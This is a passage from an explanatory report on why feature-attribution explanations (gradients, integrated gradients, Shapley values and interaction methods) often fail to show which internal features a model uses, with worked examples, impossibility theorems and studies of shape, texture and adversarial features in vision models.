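# Why attribution explanations are hard to understand when a model's features differ from a person's

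## What does an attribution explanation tell the person who reads it?

An attribution explanation gives each piece of a machine-learning model's input a score for its share of the credit for one output. If a model labels a photograph "cat", each pixel gets a score, and software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture. In a sentence, each word gets a score, and in a loan application, the scores go to entries such as income or postcode. Attribution is among the most common ways of explaining what such models do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input, and distinguishes it from explanations that use examples, rules or "what if" comparisons.

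The explainee is the person an explanation is for, such as a doctor with a scan or an applicant whom a bank has turned down. Most explainees know what a cat looks like but have little idea how a neural network works. Attribution scores come with no description of what they mean, so the explainee has to interpret them.

### A model in two steps

A model is a function f that takes an input x, usually a long list of numbers, and returns an output f(x), such as a score for the label "cat". Each entry in the list is a low-level input: one pixel value, one column of a table, or one token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads. Modern models rarely go from these entries to the output in one jump. They first combine them into other quantities and then work from those, so one can write

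f(x) = g(h(x))

where h turns the low-level inputs into internal features and g turns the internal features into an output. An internal feature is any quantity the model computes from its inputs on the way to its output. *CRAFT* (2022), a method for extracting recognisable concepts from image classifiers, rests on the same split, with the two letters swapped. A network has many layers and the cut can fall after any of them, so h and g are the analyst's choice.

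An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked inside an early classifier of this kind in 2014. Its first layers detected edges, and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. So g works only on what the layers of h compute from the pixels.

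A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a score for each token that might come next. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, and other blocks then transform that information. The word "bank" is the same token in "she rowed to the bank" and "she paid the cheque in at the bank", and only the surrounding words show which kind of bank is meant. A model that handles both sentences therefore needs different internal features for the same token.

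People also work with larger units than pixels. A high-level feature, such as a tail in an image, is a pattern across many low-level inputs. Both people and models can pick out such features, but they may not pick out the same ones. Barez and colleagues allow for this difference by defining a concept to include any distinct, reusable unit of information in a network, even one that people have no word for.

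### How the scores come about

An attribution is a score for how much one input, or one internal feature, contributed to a particular output. Every attribution method explicitly or implicitly measures this contribution against a reference input, called a baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by noting that people assign blame by imagining what would happen without the suspected cause. They use an all-black picture as the baseline for images, and for text they replace each token's numbers with zeros. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including a blurred copy of the image and the average of the data.

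The simplest of the standard methods is gradient times input. The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as input number i changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the input's own value:

score of input i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a saver who puts x₁ dollars into one investment and x₂ into another. A linear model predicts the capital ten years later as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the prediction is 115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the prediction in the second investment. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the predicted total comes from the first. Both attributions are correct, but only the gradients show where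 the next dollar would earn more, and a saver who used gradient times input to decide that would choose the wrong investment.

A gradient taken at a single point can also mislead. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit at all, even though the output would have been 0 at the baseline x = 0. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gets round this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

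score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For an image, the computer fades in the photograph from black, usually in 20 to 300 steps, and averages the gradients at each step. In the flat-topped example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(b). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

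Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method introduces the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output moves as each one arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

score of input i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n inputs, P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(P) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in P. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so whoever computes the values has to choose what replaces the missing inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the model's average output given the inputs in P. Its SHAP method brought these values into wide use. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which have far too many orders to sum over, so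 practical versions approximate the sum.

For the saver, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 105,000 and 10,000 again, because the slopes are constant along the path and the order in which the inputs are added makes no difference. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and three related methods always give the same scores on a linear model. The scores still depend on the baseline. On a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's score is the weight times the gap between the input and its average. Suppose the average saver puts 90,000 dollars into the first investment and 2,000 into the second. The scores become +10,500 and −10,000, so the second investment's score changes from positive to negative even though the model and the saver's money are the same.

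Attribution methods that agree on linear models can disagree on nonlinear ones. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. In the two-step description, the output depends only on the internal feature "the smaller of the two", which neither pair of scores includes. Ancona and colleagues make the more general point that one number per input is too little to record how inputs work together.

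### Unfaithful, unintelligible, misread

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a second program trained on explanations that people wrote can produce fluent reasons for a model's decisions, with no guarantee that the reasons have anything to do with the model. Attributions can be unfaithful too. Barez and colleagues point to evidence from 2018 that some methods are insensitive to the model's own parameters, so their heat maps can stay the same even when the model's computation changes.

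An explanation can also be entirely faithful but unintelligible. In *Explaining Any ML Model?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) imagine a user, Alice, who wants to know how a spam filter tells spam from other mail. One correct answer is the filter's whole formula, but it may have more parameters than anyone can take in. A shorter formula doesn't necessarily help. If the filter relies on a single number that is a statistical blend of hundreds of measurements of the e-mail, Alice still can't connect that number with anything she knows about spam. Renftle and colleagues call such quantities technical attributes, as opposed to interpreted attributes like the sender's domain or the presence of a phrase.

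The third failure is harder to notice because the reader is satisfied with the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studies text classifiers built in two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone, so the highlight is faithful by construction. But training could produce a selector that highlights the start of the text for one class and the end for another. The predictor could then decide from the position of the highlight, while a reader would naturally assume that the decision depended on the meaning of the words.

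To test whether this could happen in real systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlighting alone, with all the words removed. On a news-topic task where guessing scores 25%, it scored between 35% and 42%, depending on which system produced the highlights. On another task, one system's highlights gave barely more than chance. The result shows that the pattern held a usable signal where no reader would look for it, but as Jacovi and Goldberg say, it doesn't prove that any predictor used that signal.

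Unfaithful explanations have a large literature. The rest of this report is mainly about explanations that readers misread or cannot understand, and more accurate scores do not fix either problem.

### Where a model looks and what it perceives

Scores on inputs can be very informative when the inputs already mean something to the reader. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. They found that the model correctly associated the phrase "how many" with a numeric answer. It also associated the name "charles", in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, with a yes-or-no answer, which is plainly a quirk of the training data. Anyone who reads English can spot that mistake without knowing anything about the network.

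A highlighted pixel gives the reader much less information. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows attribution maps for a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The maps highlight the eyes in three faces, which the model places in the age groups 3 to 7, 25 to 32 and over 60. Achtibat and colleagues traced the internal features behind each estimate. They found large irises and round eyes for the first face, more visible white of the eye and more prominent eyebrows for the second, and heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose for the third. The three maps were nearly the same, even though the model based its estimates on quite different features. The researchers named these features by interpreting example images, so the names are somewhat uncertain.

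Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, describes this as the difference between where a model focuses and what it perceives. A model "focuses on" a region if its output depends on the pixels there, and it "perceives" the internal features that those pixels activate. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they introduced their method, writing in their conclusion that they had not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. Nine years later, Barez and colleagues still describe input attribution in a similar way, as indicating which inputs matter but leaving open how the model represents and uses them.

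In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) argue that it makes no sense to look for the exact pixel behind a decision, because "pixels are too low level a representation and are not semantically meaningful to users". They treat this as a problem of vocabulary. Deep networks owe their power to the features that their hidden layers learn, but people cannot read the networks because nobody knows what those features denote. One popular remedy is to divide the image into regions and score those instead. Weld and Bansal grant that regions are easier to look at, but the software draws them without considering how the classifier decides, so a region has no particular tie to an internal feature either. Other remedies, such as concept vectors, are used to look for familiar properties inside the model itself.

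In terms of f(x) = g(h(x)), the scores are assigned to x, but the decision depends on h(x). The reader has to infer h(x) from the scores using only their own features, such as eyes, tails, or the ordinary senses of words. Experiments with readers are needed to measure how often they infer it correctly, which depends partly on how much information about h(x) the scores preserve.

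## Why do scores on inputs fail to show which feature the model used?

An attribution method reduces everything a model does with an input to a single score. Models that compute quite different internal features can get the same scores, even when every score is correct, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell those models apart.

### Three banks with the same scores

Suppose that a bank decides on loans with a model that has two yes/no inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a job, x₂ is 1 if she has savings, and the output is the share of the requested loan that the bank grants. Three banks use different formulas:

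- The strict bank wants both, so f = x₁x₂.
- The averaging bank grants half for each, so f = (x₁ + x₂)/2.
- The lenient bank is happy with either, so f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

The scores compare an applicant who has a job and savings with a baseline of (0, 0), someone who has neither. All three banks grant the applicant the full loan, so each bank's scores must add up to 1.

Two inputs can arrive in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two numbers. At the strict bank, the first input to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each input gets (0 + 1)/2 = ½. At the lenient bank, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again gets ½. At the averaging bank, each input adds ½ in either order, so each gets ½ there too.

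Integrated gradients moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together, so that x₁ = x₂ = α along the way. The output's rate of change with x₁ is x₂ at the strict bank, ½ at the averaging bank and 1 − x₂ at the lenient bank. The scores of x₁ are therefore

strict: ∫₀¹ α dα = ½
averaging: ∫₀¹ ½ dα = ½
lenient: ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½

and the scores of x₂ are the same. But suppose the applicant spends her savings, so that the input becomes (1, 0). Now the strict bank grants nothing, the averaging bank grants half and the lenient bank grants everything. The scores of ½ and ½ give her no way of knowing which of these to expect.

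The difference between the banks cancels out in the calculation. If a bank approves a share c of the people who have just one of the two, then each input contributes c when it is added first and 1 − c when it is added last. Its average contribution is ½ for any c.

Each model can also be split into separate effects and joint effects. The strict bank has only a joint effect, of 1. The lenient bank has an effect of 1 for the job, 1 for the savings and −1 for the two together, because they overlap. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) cites John Harsanyi's 1963 result that the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the inputs involved. The job's score is therefore ½ at all three banks: 0 + ½ at the strict bank, 1 − ½ at the lenient bank, and ½ at the averaging bank, which has no joint effect.

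Gradient times input does separate these three models. At (1, 1), it gives each input a score of 1 for the strict bank, ½ for the averaging bank and 0 for the lenient bank. But it would also give both inputs 0 for a bank that ignored them and lent to everybody, so it can't distinguish that bank from the lenient one.

### Internal features that cancel out

In a model of the form f(x) = g(h(x)), an input can affect the output through many internal features at once. The chain rule of calculus adds up these routes. For gradient times input it gives

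score of input i = xᵢ · Σₖ (∂g/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂xᵢ)

with one term in the sum for each internal feature hₖ. The score is only the total, so large terms with opposite signs can leave nothing behind.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. One internal feature, h₁ = x₁ + x₂, is their total brightness, and another, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, is the contrast between them. The output is f = h₁ + h₂. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the scores are

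x₁: 3 · (1 + 1) = 6
x₂: 2 · (1 − 1) = 0

The second pixel contributes +2 through total brightness and −2 through contrast. Both features use it, but its score is zero.

Zero is the right score for x₂ if the reader only wants to know which pixels affect the output, because the formula simplifies to f = 2x₁ and changing x₂ never changes the result. But the scores don't show what the model computes, since a model that doubled x₁ and never measured contrast would get exactly the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues require any good attribution method to give the same attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input.

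The hidden features also start to matter when the cancellation holds only for some inputs. Many networks replace negative values with zero before passing them on. If this model does so, its output is f = max(h₁, 0) + max(h₂, 0). At (3, 2), the output is still 6, and x₂ still scores zero under gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives x₂ zero, since the two routes cancel all the way along the path. But if x₂ rises to 4, the contrast h₂ becomes negative, its route shuts off, and the output goes up to 7. At (3, 2), Shapley values give x₂ a score of 1, because the second pixel adds 2 to the output when it is added first. That score still doesn't show that the model has a contrast feature.

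An analyst with access to the network can examine the terms of the sum separately. Achtibat and colleagues did roughly this to find different features behind three similar heat maps of faces. Someone then has to work out what each internal feature means.

### Features that move from one input to another

Averaging scores over many cases to get a general rule from single explanations makes some sense for a table, because the income column always contains incomes. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, point out that images are different, because a high-level feature such as a zebra crossing can cover different pixels in every photograph.

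Scores on inputs can fail to show which feature a model used, even for a strip of four pixels. Suppose the model outputs 1 if any two neighbouring pixels are both bright, and 0 otherwise. Three images each contain one bright pair, at positions 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. With a black baseline, the Shapley values are ½ for each bright pixel and 0 for the others. Averaged over the three images, the four positions score 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

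The middle pixels have higher averages because they belong to more pairs, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model prefers the middle of the strip. The averages are also of little use for predicting the output. The averages of the bright pixels add up to 1/6 + 1/3 = ½ whether pixels 1 and 2 are bright or pixels 2 and 4 are, but the model outputs 1 for the neighbouring pair and 0 for the separated one. The averaged map doesn't show the feature "two bright neighbours", which is the only thing the model responds to.

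Cinà and colleagues studied a network that judges whether the red shape in an image is big or small compared with the shapes around it. The shapes appear at random positions, which makes the heat maps hard to compare, so the researchers put a box around the red shape in each image and measured what share of the total score fell inside it. Boxes make the images comparable, but only for an object that the analyst has already thought of and can locate.

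Scores on words are also hard to interpret, even though a word is the same word wherever it appears. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examined a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had a score of −0.02. The paper took two rules that a reader might infer from these scores and tested them on other sentences. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 was correct 3.1% of the time. To make it correct 90% of the time, the range had to be widened to anything from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be informative. The rule that filler words score between −0.05 and 0.05 was correct 64% of the time.

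One example in the data shows why such rules fail. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" scores −0.82, although the dataset rates the word on its own as almost neutral. The whole phrase expresses the complaint, but the method has to assign it to individual words.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

An obvious reply is to score combinations of inputs as well as single ones. For two inputs and a baseline of zero, the interaction is

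f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between two inputs is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each one alone. The strict bank gets 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the averaging bank gets 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0, and the lenient bank gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive interaction means the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means their effects overlap. The interaction therefore distinguishes the three banks, which the single scores could not do.

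With more than two inputs, the interaction of a pair can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, one of the measures studied in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), takes a weighted average over every possible set of other inputs. That average can again fail to show which feature the model used. For example, three models could each have three yes/no inputs. The first outputs the average of the inputs, the second outputs 1 if at least two inputs are present, and the third outputs 1 if an odd number are present.

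| Model | Output with 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs present | Each single score | Each pair's interaction | Interaction of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| At least two | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ⅓ | 0 | −2 |
| Odd number | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ⅓ | 0 | 4 |

In the "at least two" model, a pair of inputs has an interaction of +1 when the third input is absent and −1 when it is present, so the average is zero. These models differ only in their three-way interaction. In general, n yes/no inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and describing a model's outputs for them can take 2ⁿ numbers.

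The number of interactions to compute grows very quickly as the groups of pixels get larger. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels even if one ignores colour. They form about 1.26 billion pairs and about 21 trillion groups of three. No one could compute all of these interactions in practice, let alone read them.

Recent methods avoid some of this computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) hides various combinations of inputs from a model and records how its output changes. It writes the output as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of inputs. Each term is a fixed coefficient whose sign is flipped when an odd number of the group's inputs are present. For all three banks, the coefficients for the job alone and the savings alone are −¼, but the joint coefficient is ¼ for the strict bank, 0 for the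 averaging bank and −¼ for the lenient bank. The coefficient for the empty group is the bank's average output over all four kinds of applicant, which is ¼, ½ and ¾ respectively.

If nearly all the terms are close to zero, a method doesn't need to check them one by one. SPEX, the method from Kang and colleagues, chooses which inputs to hide using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each measurement mixes many terms together, and a decoder identifies the few groups that could have produced the results. With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five inputs, although there are more than 75 million groups of exactly five. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that check every group.

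SPEX finds interactions between inputs that single-input scores miss. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-input methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, as though each were praise, while SPEX identifies the interaction between them. On three text datasets, the interactions SPEX found predicted the model's output on partly hidden inputs up to 20% better than single-input scores did. For one question about a 128-sentence text, the top three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

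Kang and colleagues also examined an error by GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues think this suggests that the model may have overfitted to the well-known version of the puzzle. That seems plausible to anyone who knows the puzzle, but the scores only show that the four words together pushed the answer in the wrong direction. The researchers supplied the interpretation that the internal feature means "this is the famous puzzle".

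Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that interactions tend to be nested, so if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. On film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one member from a top interaction were also top interactions. Decision trees are good at learning nested structure, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on partly hidden inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The trees do worse when the interactions are not nested.

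The newest of these methods is ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues. Like ProxySPEX, it starts from trees, but it extracts the interactions faster, can correct for the trees' errors, and was more accurate across 54 datasets. The bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of k inputs out of n, so Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs or for very large numbers of runs.

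This is real progress, but the inputs are still fairly coarse. The images in Butler and colleagues' tests had 60 to 85 inputs each, counting image patches and caption words. Like the image regions that Weld and Bansal discuss, these patches need not match any internal feature. Interaction scores also describe only how inputs affect the output. In the model with the cancelling features, f = 2x₁, every interaction is zero, so the scores don't reveal the contrast feature.

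The results are also hard to read. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, a good description of a model's behaviour on a single input took about 200 terms. Both they and Kang and colleagues list readability among the limitations of their methods. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, take a similar view of SPEX, which Yu helped to develop. They write that complex logical combinations of words "remain difficult to interpret for researchers". They also point out that the human annotations were a flat set of text passages. Agreement with those annotations shows that SPEX found the right passages, but it is little evidence that people understand how the passages combine.

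### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large family of methods for computing single scores cannot avoid these problems. It examines whether a score on an input can show how the output would respond if that input changed somewhat, which is a more modest question than which internal feature a model uses. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help or hurt. If the scores cannot answer that, they also cannot distinguish between internal features that would make the output respond differently.

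The theorems cover every method that is linear and also complete, so that its scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have got on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. There are two further assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously within some distance δ of its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
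- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain any behaviour of interest near the current input, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A model with one input is enough to show the idea. Let the applicant's income be x = 1 and the baseline income be 0, on some scale. Completeness leaves only one possible score, f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

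rising: f(x) = x
falling: f(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x after that

Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, so income scores 1 in both. But a small raise increases the rising model's output and lowers the falling model's. This can happen with other scores too. If the falling model keeps its shape near x = 1 but starts from 6 at the baseline, the score becomes −5, and a small raise has the same effect as before. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the current input, some model has both. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because one can always build models that depend on only one of them.

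The main theorem follows from this. Suppose a reader has some rule for deciding from the scores whether a model is rising or falling. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing at random. If the rule catches every falling model at least 90% of the time, there are rising models that it wrongly calls falling at least 90% of the time (or as close to that as one likes). The same goes for rules about whether the output depends on an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. Without further assumptions, that doesn't follow.

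Someone has to construct the misleading models, and training might never produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies to this objection. The first is a calculation for very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is random and n is fixed. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

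The other reply is a set of experiments on ordinary trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Each test changed one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because the networks there had learned simpler functions. On the images, every method was about as good as chance. The image results are a little less serious than they sound, because the tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and few people want to know what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter. The table results are more worrying, because people do ask what would happen if, for example, their income changed.

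*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result using only very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues need a rich set of models. In the strict bank example, if one score per input had to add up to the right output for every applicant, the job and the savings would each need a score of 0, but the two scores would have to add up to 1. A single score for the group "job and savings" solves this problem. *Sum-of-Parts* includes a positive result for scores on groups, but a person or an algorithm still has to find the right groups.

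The theorems leave several options open. If the model is linear, complete and linear methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the question is only about very small changes, the gradient answers it reliably. For larger changes, one can simply change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes when the output cannot change faster than some rate L. To detect whether moving one input by up to δ changes the output by at least ε, n random trials succeed with probability

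1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials already give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, however, and for ten inputs, such as the pixels of a small watermark on an X-ray, it comes to roughly 20,000 runs. The user also has to know which inputs to change. With income that is easy, but with a pattern of pixels that only the model picks out, the user would first have to find the pattern.

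## How far do a model's features differ from the ones people use?

Translating an internal feature into familiar terms can be easy, hard or impossible, as Renftle and colleagues illustrate with their spam filter. Suppose the filter uses a single number that is 1 if the e-mail contains the word "money" and 0 otherwise. Alice, the user, can learn what that number means in one sentence. Now suppose the filter instead uses a statistical blend of many measurements that correlates with the presence of "money". A translation exists, but nobody knows it until someone looks for the correlation. Finally, the blend may not match any term people have for describing e-mails, in which case no translation exists. An attribution method would score the words of the e-mail in all three cases, and Alice couldn't tell from the scores which case she was in.

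Renftle and colleagues argue that a function from an image's pixel colours to its label is nearly always either complicated or inaccurate. An object can cover different pixels in every photograph, so a short formula in pixels will mislabel many images, and an accurate one will be almost as complex as the network.

In f(x) = g(h(x)), much of this complexity is in h, which has to build shapes and objects out of pixels. People can already recognise an ear, so an explanation for them can leave out h and describe only g, for example "pointed ears and whiskers, therefore a cat". But this works only if h(x) contains something close to ears and whiskers. Renftle and colleagues see the same problem in models that make predictions about a material from the states of its atoms, when users observe only large-scale changes.

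### Shape and texture

In 2018, image classifiers seemed to use very different features from people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested both on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of the period, did so only 22.1% of the time. A heat map could not have revealed this difference, because the cat's shape and the elephant's skin occupy the same pixels.

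The training task partly explains the result. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, so the task can often be done without whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

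In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identify problems with the earlier test. The textures often included pieces of outline and filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. For local shape, they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. For texture, they smoothed the surfaces but mostly kept the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered pictures into 16 categories.

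| | Local shape damaged | Texture damaged | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(Each figure is the share of normal accuracy that remained.)

On this test, the older network relied mainly on small details of shape, and newer training made the same architecture much more like people. CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions, nearly matched people. The method is imperfect because no filter removes exactly one kind of information, and a ResNet-50 had classified most of the test images with great confidence. The features a network relies on also depend on the subject matter. ResNet-50 networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images relied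 more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the shape-bias score, which is the number of correct shape answers divided by all correct answers. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 0.8, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score therefore shows which cue a model follows more often when the two conflict, but not how well it recognises either one. Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original cue-conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement about the textures was only 0.29, compared with 0.80 for a new set of images that the team designed.

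### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful features are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace such errors to patterns that really do help with classification. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label,

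E[y · f(x)]

and its robust usefulness is the same average after an opponent has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)]

Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.8. The allowed changes to the input can lower the first by 0.1, to 0.7, and the second by 2, to −1.2, so the second now points to the wrong label. A faint pattern spread over many pixels can behave like the second feature, because a change too small to see may be enough to reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the first feature over the second.

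To show that real images contain predictive patterns that people don't notice, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of altered pictures. For example, they changed a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Every label in the set looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about cats. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and they warn that explanations that favour human-looking features can hide the ones the model actually uses.

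*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Fooling a network with an invisible change therefore doesn't prove that it uses an invisible feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these predictive patterns are entangled with features people would recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks lose some accuracy without the patterns, and suggests that people may miss them simply because human perception is limited.

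A more recent experiment did the opposite, changing pictures heavily while the network's answer stayed right. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) removed the original texture of small photographs and kept only part of the edges, but the network still labelled all of them correctly. A vision transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy on these images than a second convolutional network did, even though vision transformers tend to rely more on shape. The models were small, but the result suggests that texture bias isn't the whole explanation and that making models prefer shape won't be enough to make them see as people do.

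### Can people name and locate a model's features?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand the features inside six vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which serve as starting points for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

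A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers extracted features by training a sparse autoencoder on each model. This second network rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For each of 559 images, they chose the three entries that mattered most to the model's prediction.

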